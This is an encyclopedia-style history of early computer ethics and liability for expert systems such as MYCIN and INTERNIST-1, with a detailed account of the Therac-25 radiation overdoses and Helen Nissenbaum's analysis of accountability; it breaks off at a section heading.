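# Computer ethics and liability for expert systems before modern AI safety

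## Expert systems and the people who questioned them

An expert system is a computer program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a particular case and gives a diagnosis, a recommendation or a decision. University researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1980s companies sold them for jobs ranging from interpreting lung tests to configuring computer orders. Many of the best-known examples were medical, which raised the question of who is responsible when a doctor follows a program's advice and the patient is harmed. The doctor trusted the program, the programmers never met the patient, and the specialists whose knowledge went into the rules may not know that the hospital uses it.

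From the late 1970s to about 2000, philosophers, lawyers, safety engineers and professional societies argued over that question, both for expert systems and for computers generally. Computer ethics, the academic study of the moral questions computers raise and the duties of the people who build them, took shape in the same years. Much of the dispute depended on how expert systems reached their conclusions.

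### Rules, chains and weights

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds what specialists know, mostly as IF-THEN rules. The inference engine is general-purpose code that selects rules and applies them to the case. A knowledge engineer fills the knowledge base by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules, usually over many rounds of trial and correction.

Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, a law-journal note on liability, gave about the smallest example possible:

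- Symptom rule: IF the patient has a running nose, a temperature and sneezing, THEN the patient has a cold.
- Aspirin rule: IF the patient has a cold, THEN prescribe aspirin.

If the goal is to find a prescription, the engine looks for a rule that ends in one and finds the aspirin rule. That rule applies only if the patient has a cold. The stored facts don't establish this, so the engine looks for a rule that concludes "cold" and finds the symptom rule. No rule concludes "running nose", so the program prompts the user for an answer. Three yes answers satisfy the symptom rule, its conclusion satisfies the aspirin rule, and the program prints its advice. Programmers call this backward chaining because the search runs from the goal back to the data.

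MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, worked this way on a much larger scale. It recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book about the project, MYCIN's knowledge base had 450 rules and about 1,000 other facts, and its list of possible causes had 120 organisms.

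Infections are rarely as clear-cut as the cold example. The specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the same book, recounts. The team therefore attached a certainty factor to most rules, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, the combined factor is

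CF = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

A household rule can be added to the symptom rule: IF someone at home has a cold, THEN the patient has a cold, with a factor of 0.5. If the symptom rule has a factor of 0.6 and both rules apply, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The household rule closes half the gap between 0.6 and 1, which represents certainty. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The engine then multiplies this result by the factor of the next rule in the chain, so an aspirin rule with a factor of 0.9 would recommend aspirin at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. MYCIN dropped lines of reasoning whose support did not exceed 0.2.

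The arithmetic is simple but has some odd consequences. Ten rules with a weak factor of 0.1 each combine to about 0.65, because the formula treats every rule as new evidence. In early versions, a single contrary rule could also outweigh many favourable ones. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but one unfavourable rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold. The team changed that part of the calculation in about 1977.

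A harder problem was what the certainty factors meant. Some came from published statistics on disease, but most mixed the likelihood of an organism with the danger of missing it. MYCIN's rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, and left out other organisms that also infect burns. That may well be good medicine, but it was a judgement about acceptable risk, and the doctor using the program would have seen only a number. Shortliffe set out many of the model's limits in an internal memo in January 1976, along with five alternatives. He argued for careful consideration of one, but the team never implemented it, largely because the program's advice was already so good. Certainty factors became the "standard approach" in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, though *From Certainty Factors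 to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and Shortliffe, later recommended a replacement grounded in probability theory.

### How good the programs were

The claim that MYCIN gave good advice rests mainly on a blinded test by Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Each case had ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the other eight came from five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program.

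The raters found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The treating doctors scored 57.5%, the five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN covered the treatable organism in all ten cases, as did three of the five specialists.

MYCIN's result was strong, but the sample was small. The best of the Stanford specialists scored 62.5%, only two ratings behind MYCIN, and the significance test that Yu and colleagues reported covered the spread among all ten prescribers, including a medical student. In a more careful later summary, the team reported that the outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with the Stanford experts. I would give equal weight to the finding that the specialists seldom satisfied one another.

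 For anyone who wanted to hold a program to the care that a competent specialist gives, that was a warning about the yardstick.

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was far broader and covered all of internal medicine. It held profiles of more than 500 diseases and scored them against the patient's findings instead of chaining rules. A disease gained points for each finding it explained and lost points for expected findings that were absent and for findings it left unexplained. The program settled on a diagnosis once its score was 90 points above its nearest competitor's.

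*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, where an invited physician, the case discussant, reasons through a difficult case before the pathologist reveals the answer. The 19 cases contained 43 confirmed major diagnoses.

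| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, ranked first but unresolved | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct, of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The totals of 25, 28 and 35 were widely repeated. Mortimer took them from a magazine article and described panels of physicians and experts competing against the computer, but there was no panel, and the 35 was the discussants' total. The selection of cases matters more than these errors. Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 cases and kept only the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, since the program could not name a disease it had no profile for. A hospital could not have screened its patients that way. The program's most frequent error was attributing findings to the wrong cause,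 and it could not withdraw a diagnosis once it had made one. Its builders called it a research tool, not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

### From the laboratory to the market

Neither program reached routine care. The Stanford team planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. The team retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978, a year before the blinded evaluation was published. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists several reasons. MYCIN ran only on expensive research computers, its consultations were long, it covered a narrow set of infections, and the doctors at a teaching hospital did not much want the help. Liability was also a factor, because a physician who acts on advice without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. Even an accurate program was therefore of little use if it could not explain its advice.

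In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) recalled that INTERNIST-1 needed 60 to 90 minutes for each case and ran only through a Stanford computing facility. Its knowledge base survived in QMR, a program for personal computers that went on sale in 1990. Sales later faltered, which Miller attributed to poor training of users, and QMR has since left the market. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), Eta Berner and colleagues tested QMR and three commercial rivals on 105 hard cases and found that none of the four was best on every measure. The more modest programs fared better. PUFF, an offshoot of MYCIN that interpreted lung-function tests, was in daily use at a San Francisco hospital when Mortimer wrote.

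Expert systems had a larger boom outside medicine, followed by a sharper fall. A leading commercial example was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which components a customer's computer order required. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report that XCON was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. They also write that the AI industry, including robots, vision systems and specialised hardware, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Part of the industry was already failing by then. Many expert systems ran on expensive machines built for the programming language Lisp, and the market for these machines collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up. Lisp Machines Inc., one of the main makers, went bankrupt that year, and many expert-system firms closed or changed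 business in the years that followed. In medicine, Miller and Masarie (1990) wrote in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that time had tempered the enthusiasm of the 1970s with realism.

### The philosophers

Worry about computers is older than expert systems. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1948 that automatic machines had unheard-of potential for good and evil. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966.

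Computer ethics became a separate academic field later. The philosopher Walter Maner named it in the mid-1970s, and Deborah Johnson published one of its first textbooks in 1985. Johnson thought that computers raised familiar moral questions in new forms. But Maner argued in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* that the field needed problems of its own to justify its separate existence, and that computers created such problems.

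James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave computer ethics its lasting definition. Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, argued that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do any activity that can be described in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps. Computers therefore spread everywhere and give people new choices. Often no rule covers a new choice, or the existing rules fit badly, and Moor called this gap a policy vacuum. A conceptual vacuum often lies behind it. For instance, before anyone can write a policy for protecting software, they must settle whether a program is an idea, a text or a process. Stealing an office computer raises no such question, so Moor left that case to ordinary ethics.

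Moor's second argument bears more directly on expert systems. Most of what a computer does is invisible to its users, and he distinguished three ways this matters. People can hide abuse in a program, like the programmer who diverted fractions of a cent from bank interest into his own account. Programmers can also build in value judgements, sometimes without noticing. For example, the simulator used to train operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant never produced simultaneous, independent malfunctions, which the operators faced in the 1979 accident. MYCIN's extra weight for *Pseudomonas* also fits this description fairly well. Finally, some calculations are too long for anyone to check.

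It is less clear that "vacuum" is the right word for injuries, because courts already had several bodies of law for harm caused by people and by goods, although programs fitted each of them awkwardly. Moor's definition allows for that, since it includes existing policies that seem inadequate. The early literature also mixed ethics and law freely. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020) describes an anthology that Johnson edited with John Snapper, in which the first part consists mostly of professional codes and the second deals largely with liability.

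### The lawyers

American lawyers were writing about injuries from defective medical programs by 1981. They considered three main legal routes, and one of Mortimer's hypothetical cases shows how the routes differ. A family buys a diagnostic program for home use. The program recommends an antihistamine to someone with breathing trouble without first asking about asthma, thyroid disease or diabetes, and the person is badly hurt.

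Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the developer fell below the standard of care, which is what the law expects of someone in that role, and that this failure caused the injury. The argument is therefore about the developer's conduct, such as whether a careful developer would have included the question about asthma and whether anyone tested the program on a patient with asthma. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files, and Mortimer doubted that an ordinary plaintiff could even identify the fault in the code. A doctor who relied carelessly on a program's advice could also be sued for negligence.

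Under strict product liability, makers and sellers pay for injuries caused by a defective product however careful they were, and everyone in the chain of distribution can be held liable. One justification is that a mass producer can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. Mortimer therefore favoured strict liability for mass-produced programs and negligence for those custom-built for a single hospital. She also wanted negligence to apply to mistakes in a program's design, which is a large exception for software. It is hard to say whether a missing question about asthma would count as a design mistake.

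In contract law, a warranty is a promise about the quality of what is sold, either stated by the seller or implied by law. A claim on the box that the program identifies emergencies is an express warranty. American sales law also implies a promise that goods from a merchant are fit for their ordinary purpose, and sometimes that they suit a particular purpose for which the buyer relied on the seller's judgement. The buyer has to prove only that the goods fell short of the promise. But sellers can often disclaim these warranties, and when a hospital buys the program, the injured patient is usually not a party to the sale.

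### Campaigners, collectors of failures and safety engineers

Other critics worried more about nuclear war than about who should pay after an accident. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of discussions among computer scientists in Palo Alto, California, in 1981. Its first concern was the military's growing reliance on computers for nuclear warning and command. Members later argued that nobody could adequately test the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, before it was needed.

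Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, started the RISKS Forum in August 1985 under the ACM's sponsorship. Readers of this moderated electronic digest sent in reports of computer failures, from billing errors to fatal accidents, and argued over the causes. RISKS gave engineers and ethicists a shared collection of cases. The collection could not show how often computers failed, because readers reported the failures that caught their attention and nobody counted the systems that worked.

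AI researchers seem to have played a small part in this debate. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for words connected with ethics. At the leading AI and robotics conferences, the rate never rose much above 12 matches per thousand papers, while in general computing journals it reached about 80. The count is crude, since the list of words included "secure" but left out "liability" and "safety". Some builders of medical systems did take part. For example, Randolph Miller of the INTERNIST project co-wrote an article in 1985 on the ethical and legal issues of clinical programs.

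Safety engineers brought methods from aviation and weapons programmes, which aimed to prevent accidents. In a hazard analysis, they start from the harms a system could cause and work back to the conditions that would produce them. Then they add interlocks, which are devices or checks that stop the machine from operating in a dangerous state. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Irvine, became the best-known person to apply these methods to software, largely through her investigation with Clark Turner of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses.

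## How the Therac-25 overdosed its patients

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation, and its software was a control program, not an expert system. The software moved parts of the machine into position and turned the beam on and off rather than giving advice. A doctor could have ignored a bad recommendation from MYCIN, but the Therac-25 delivered its overdoses before anyone could react. The accidents are therefore good evidence of how faulty software reaches hospitals and how a manufacturer handles complaints about it, but they have little bearing on when a professional may rely on a program's advice.

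In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed six overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. They worked from letters, lawsuit depositions and internal memos of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They had no detailed information about how the manufacturer developed the software and learned nothing about the programmer's background.

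### A machine without its predecessor's interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state corporation, made the Therac-25. It had already built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French firm, CGR. Both were older machines with a computer added. The computer made them more convenient to use, but they could run without it and kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. It chose to omit some of the Therac-20's hardware safeguards and relied on software checks instead. The machine went on sale in late 1982, and AECL installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada.

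Much depended on a turntable that rotated equipment into the path of the beam. It had three positions:

- Electron position, for tumours near the surface. Magnets spread a narrow electron beam over the treatment area.
- X-ray position, for deeper tumours. The electrons strike a target, which gives off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbs so much that the electron current has to be about 100 times greater than in electron treatment.
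- Field-light position, for lining up the patient. A mirror and a lamp show where the beam will fall, and the beam itself should be off.

If the machine fired the X-ray current with the turntable in either of the other positions, the patient would get a massive overdose. Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent that. On the Therac-25, the computer both moved the turntable and checked its position, using signals from three small switches.

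A single programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code begun for the Therac-6 in 1972, and left very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that he meant hours of use.

Operators got used to harmless faults. A serious fault caused a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset. A lesser one caused a "treatment pause", and the operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing the P key. Many error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 low-dose faults on some days. One operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

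### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgery on his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. (The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is around 200 rads.) The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, because most of her patients were treated with X-rays. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she turned it on.

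After a moment, the machine paused the treatment and displayed the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed 6 of 202 units delivered, which suggested the dose was too low, and the operator pressed P to continue.

The man had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to get help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later. The display had shown an underdose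 because the intense beam saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose, which made them read low.

The software ran several tasks side by side, and they exchanged information through shared variables, places in memory that more than one task could read or change. Leveson and Turner traced the failure from AECL's own description of the code:

1. The operator enters X-ray mode and reaches the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the mode and marks data entry as complete.
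2. The data-entry routine looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts setting the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. Within those 8 seconds, the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the new mode.
4. A separate task reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The magnets are ready. The data-entry routine has missed the edit, finds data entry marked as complete and hands over to the next stage with the X-ray beam settings still in place.

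While the magnets were being set, the program ran a delay routine several times. The routine checked for edits only while a certain flag was on, but it turned the flag off at the end of its first run, so it missed every later edit. The "complete" mark was also misleading, because it showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen at some point, not that it was still there.

Programmers call this a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two overlapping activities finishes first, here the operator's correction or the setting of the magnets. Fast typing produced the overdose, so an experienced operator was more likely to cause one than a slow beginner.

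On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The patient died three weeks later. This time the operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with her until they could reproduce the message. Hager needed practice to type fast enough, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to type quickly. AECL then measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, although later simulations at different clinics gave widely varying doses.

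### Blown fuses in Chicago

The Therac-20 contained the same bug that killed two people in Tyler, Texas. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine's fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class started, and then the trouble would disappear for months. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, worked out that new students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that some of those editing sequences set off the fault. It was only a nuisance there because the Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on.

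The Therac-20 and Therac-25 are about as close to a controlled comparison as accident investigators are likely to get. Leveson (2017) concluded in *The Therac-25* that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because safety depends on the machine it controls. The Therac-20's hardware had been hiding the fault, so years of trouble-free use were weak evidence that the software would be safe on the Therac-25. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the newer machine used any Therac-20 code.

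The FDA's approval process relied on a similar comparison. To sell the Therac-25, AECL only had to notify the agency and show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. Such a comparison made it easy to overlook the importance of a few missing circuits.

### The counter at Yakima

The sixth accident had a different cause. On 17 January 1987 a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State was due to receive 86 rads, including 7 for two check films. The operator moved the turntable to the field-light position to line up the beam, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The console showed that the beam was ready. He turned it on, saw that no dose had registered and, when the machine paused, pressed P. The patient reported a burning feeling in the chest. AECL's measurements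 suggested a total of 8,000 to 10,000 rads. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose.

While the machine was being set up, the program ran a test routine several hundred times, adding 1 to a shared variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte of memory, which can hold whole numbers only from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. As a result, the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as this happened, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the field-light position.

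AECL repaired the software by storing a fixed non-zero number on each pass instead of adding 1, since the program had never needed a count.

An AECL quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident too, but nine months later the company still had not installed them. They included a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. If he was right, the circuit is the most likely reason, because it would have protected patients from a bug that nobody had found yet.

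Nobody has established what caused the first three overdoses. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the one at Hamilton, Ontario, probably involved the Yakima fault.

### Safety figures that left out the program

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a hazard analysis drawn as a branching diagram. In a fault tree, the probability of an accident is roughly the sum of the fail
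probabilities if any one of several unlikely failures is enough to cause it, and their product if several independent failures must occur together.

AECL's fault tree assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. The report gave no justification for either figure. According to the report, testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis excluded any that remained. It considered only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

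Even if the figures were right, they were estimates of how often a physical fault would make a sound program go wrong. At Tyler the computer executed its instructions as written. Once Hager had practised the keystrokes, he could produce Malfunction 54 at will, so the probability of the malfunction was close to 1 for a fast typist making that correction. How often it happened in practice would depend on operators' habits, which AECL's fault tree did not cover.

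In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware* (1995), Leveson accused AECL of confusing reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. *Fatal Dose* (1994), an article in the magazine *Saturday Night*, reported 20,000 earlier treatments at the first clinic alone, which seems high for a machine that had been there about six months. Even 20,000 treatments without an accident could not have supported AECL's figures. By a standard statistical rule, they would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 3 in 20,000 per treatment. That limit is millions of times higher than 10⁻¹¹, although the comparison is rough because AECL's figure had no clear unit.

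After the Hamilton accident in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the turntable's position switches. They redesigned the system so that the computer could still identify the turntable's position if one switch failed. AECL then told hospitals that the redesign had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, but admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

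Leveson and Turner could only guess where the 100,000-fold figure came from. Switches of this kind typically fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. If an accident now needed two independent failures, its probability would be 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100,000 times smaller. But that calculation covers only the switches. If, for illustration, a software fault could cause the same accident with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the total risk would fall from 0.00011 to about 0.0001, or by roughly 9%.

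### What each hospital heard

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | The suspected fault was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Probably a faulty switch |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Neither the machine nor the operator could have caused the injury |
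| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose was impossible, perhaps an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's test | Software fault, after Hager reproduced it |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | A second software fault |

The Marietta patient told the technician at once that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. She later lost her breast and the use of her arm. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later its engineers told him it could not. The patient sued. According to the Tyler physicist, AECL received official notice in November 1985, but the company later told the FDA it had learned of the injury only in March 1986. No investigation followed the suit.

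After the Hamilton overdose, AECL told American users to check the turntable by eye, but its letter did not mention that anyone had been hurt. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, but AECL did not. The regulator also wanted dose-rate faults to force a complete reset, so that operators could not press P to continue, but AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

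In December 1985, a patient at Yakima developed striped reddening on her hip. The staff x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the company sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the reddening and said there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed 100,000-fold improvement had helped to persuade them.

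Hager recalled a similar answer after the first Tyler accident, when he asked about other overdoses and AECL staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of none. The company had investigated the Hamilton accident less than eight months earlier. At Tyler, its engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found no such fault. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, four days before the second Tyler patient received his overdose.

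It is unclear whether AECL's staff concealed what they knew or failed to connect the reports. Comments by FDA investigators suggest that the company had no procedure for following up suspected accidents. Either way, each hospital knew of only one strange injury, and AECL was the only organisation they had all turned to.

The reporting rules helped little. Manufacturers and importers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not have to until Congress changed the law in 1990. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), testimony by the US Congress's audit office, found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to hear from reported anything in a given year. GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases*, also from 1989, studied the most serious class of recall, which eventually included the Therac-25. The FDA had an incident report on file for only about half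 of those recalls when it assessed the danger.

### Five revisions

The FDA first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department. On 15 April 1986 AECL filed its own report and wrote to users, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open as a temporary remedy. AECL did not explain why. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective, told AECL to write to users again and describe the hazard, and demanded a corrective action plan.

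AECL sent the first version in June. Its six items included a fix for the Tyler bug and the circuit that would shut off the beam without relying on software. The FDA asked for a detailed test plan and software documentation. In September AECL replied that it had no single test plan, but that its changes improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The first revision, in November, added 12 software changes. The FDA then insisted that all dose-related faults stop treatment completely and that AECL repeat its tests after every later software change. AECL submitted a second revision just before Christmas.

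The second Yakima accident happened less than four weeks later. In February 1987 the FDA called for a hardware interlock on the turntable and had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment, advice that stood until August. In an internal memo, the agency explained that it could expect the plan to correct the Tyler fault but could not be reasonably confident in the system as a whole.

AECL's third revision, in March, covered the Yakima fault. Users, regulators and the company then met and agreed in a single day on what still needed changing. Several hospitals had already made their own changes. Vancouver, for instance, had fitted an extra interlock, which AECL called redundant. The fourth revision followed in May, but it did not cover four hazardous subsystems later identified in a new safety analysis, so AECL issued a fifth in July. Near the end, an FDA reviewer noticed test results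 that appeared to show that the repair for the Tyler bug did not work. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

The final plan included the independent shutdown circuit, clearer error messages and the turntable sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended in September 1985. Leveson and Turner thought the FDA's response impressive for an agency with so little experience of software, and the questions it asked support their view. But the agency began its careful scrutiny only after at least four patients had received overdoses, and Leveson later judged its follow-through weak.

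### Why repairing the bugs was not enough

Leveson and Turner argued that it was misleading to blame the accidents on a software error alone, as most earlier accounts had, because fixing each bug as it was found had not made the machine safe. The Yakima and Tyler faults were unrelated, and by February 1987 the FDA knew of two further hazards. In one, certain editing keys could start the beam while the operator was still correcting the prescription. In the other, the program replaced very low doses with a stored value without alerting the operator.

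Leveson and Turner expected that there would always be another bug, so they recommended designing the machine so that no single software error could injure a patient, and investigating every report of harm. AECL's later safety analysis supports the design recommendation. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled beam spreading and energy and found no path that would make it fail, but the code was too complex for much confidence in that result. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

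Both known faults were arguably elementary ones that a competent team would have avoided. Leveson and Turner agreed that AECL had neglected basic software engineering, and they wanted simpler code and much better testing. But their case for interlocks does not depend on the programmer being unusually bad. The Therac-20 had the same bug, and its interlocks kept patients from being harmed.

The remedy is harder to apply to expert systems, because a circuit can detect an excessive beam but not the wrong antibiotic. Leveson and Turner confined their lessons to computers that control dangerous devices, and they noted that coding errors like these were unusual even there. Most computer-related accidents came from faults in the requirements, such as a situation the designers had overlooked. Mortimer's home diagnostic program, which recommended an antihistamine without asking about asthma, could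 have had that kind of fault with no errors in its code.

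## How responsibility gets lost when computers are involved

Leveson and Turner showed in detail how the Therac-25 injured six people, but they called the injuries accidents and did not wish "to criticize the manufacturer of the equipment or anyone else". In *Computing and Accountability* (1994, reprinted in Weckert's 2007 anthology *Computer Ethics*), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum objected that their own evidence pointed to people who ought to answer for what happened. She argued that if investigators of complicated failures never ask who was to blame, society will get used to injuries that nobody has to answer for.

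Nissenbaum expanded the argument in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which starts from the conditions for blaming someone and then describes four barriers to applying them when computers are involved.

### Cause and fault

Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Nissenbaum holds that a person is to blame for a harm if two conditions hold:

- Cause: what the person did, or failed to do, was a significant factor in the harm. It need not have been the only one.
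- Fault: the person intended the harm, or was reckless or negligent.

Requiring intention to hold someone responsible would be too strict. In 1988 Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread across the internet and, because of a bug, did widespread damage he had not intended. Few people thought his lack of intent excused him.

In simple cases, such as when someone throws a stone through a window, the person who caused the harm is also the person at fault. When computers are involved, cause and fault tend to lie with different people. The operator at Tyler turned on the beam, which made her the most direct human cause of the overdose, but she had little reason to distrust a screen that showed the settings as verified. The people most plausibly at fault worked for a manufacturer in another country and had made their decisions years earlier.

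### Four barriers, tested on the Therac-25

The problem of many hands arises because organisations produce most software. Committees make decisions, managers pass them down, programmers reuse other people's code, and a different firm may build the machine that the code controls. Nissenbaum lists nine groups whose work contributed to the Therac-25 injuries, from AECL's designers and executives to hospital physicists and the technicians at the controls.

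The Therac-25 is an unusual example in that a single programmer wrote its software, so AECL knew whose code was faulty. But the bug was deadly only on a machine without hardware interlocks, and AECL's safety analysis had ignored programming errors. Everyone involved could say, with some truth, that the harm also depended on someone else's decision. The barrier to assigning responsibility came from how AECL divided its decisions, not from the size of the programming team.

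Another barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. Nissenbaum accepts that every large program has bugs, but she objects to concluding that nobody could have prevented a particular one. She compares two engineering disasters. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed although its builders had followed the best knowledge of the day, and analysts tend to agree that nobody was to blame. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite known problems with its seals, and critics called that reckless. People who treat all bugs as natural hazards treat every software failure like the bridge collapse, as if nobody were to blame.

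The second Yakima overdose is comparable to the *Challenger* disaster. Even if the counter bug was bad luck, AECL had by then been planning an independent shutdown circuit for nine months and had not installed it.

People also blame the computer itself, like the bank clerk who attributes a mistake to "the system". Nissenbaum thinks this is tempting because computers now do jobs that used to belong to people in positions of responsibility. A doctor who prescribes the wrong antibiotic has to answer for it if the patient dies, but if the advice came from MYCIN, it is easy to blame the program and not look for a responsible person. People can still be responsible when the computer is the more direct cause of harm, just as a murderer is responsible for a death that a bullet caused more directly.

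This barrier, blaming the computer, fits the Therac-25 less well. For most of two years, AECL and many hospital staff wrongly cleared the machine of suspicion. When the Marietta patient said it had burned her, the technician told her that was impossible. Many accounts later blamed the software alone. Misplaced trust in computers can evidently hide responsibility as well as misplaced blame can, and it does so earlier, while there is still time to protect the next patient.

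The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their programs while their licences denied responsibility for almost anything the programs did. Nissenbaum found this inconsistent, since the owner of a dog that bites a passer-by is responsible for the bite. A licence that disclaims all responsibility also leaves the victim without compensation. The Marietta patient did sue AECL, but they settled, so no court ruled on who was liable. A settlement may compensate the victim, but it can still leave everyone else without an explanation.

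### Nissenbaum's remedies and the replies

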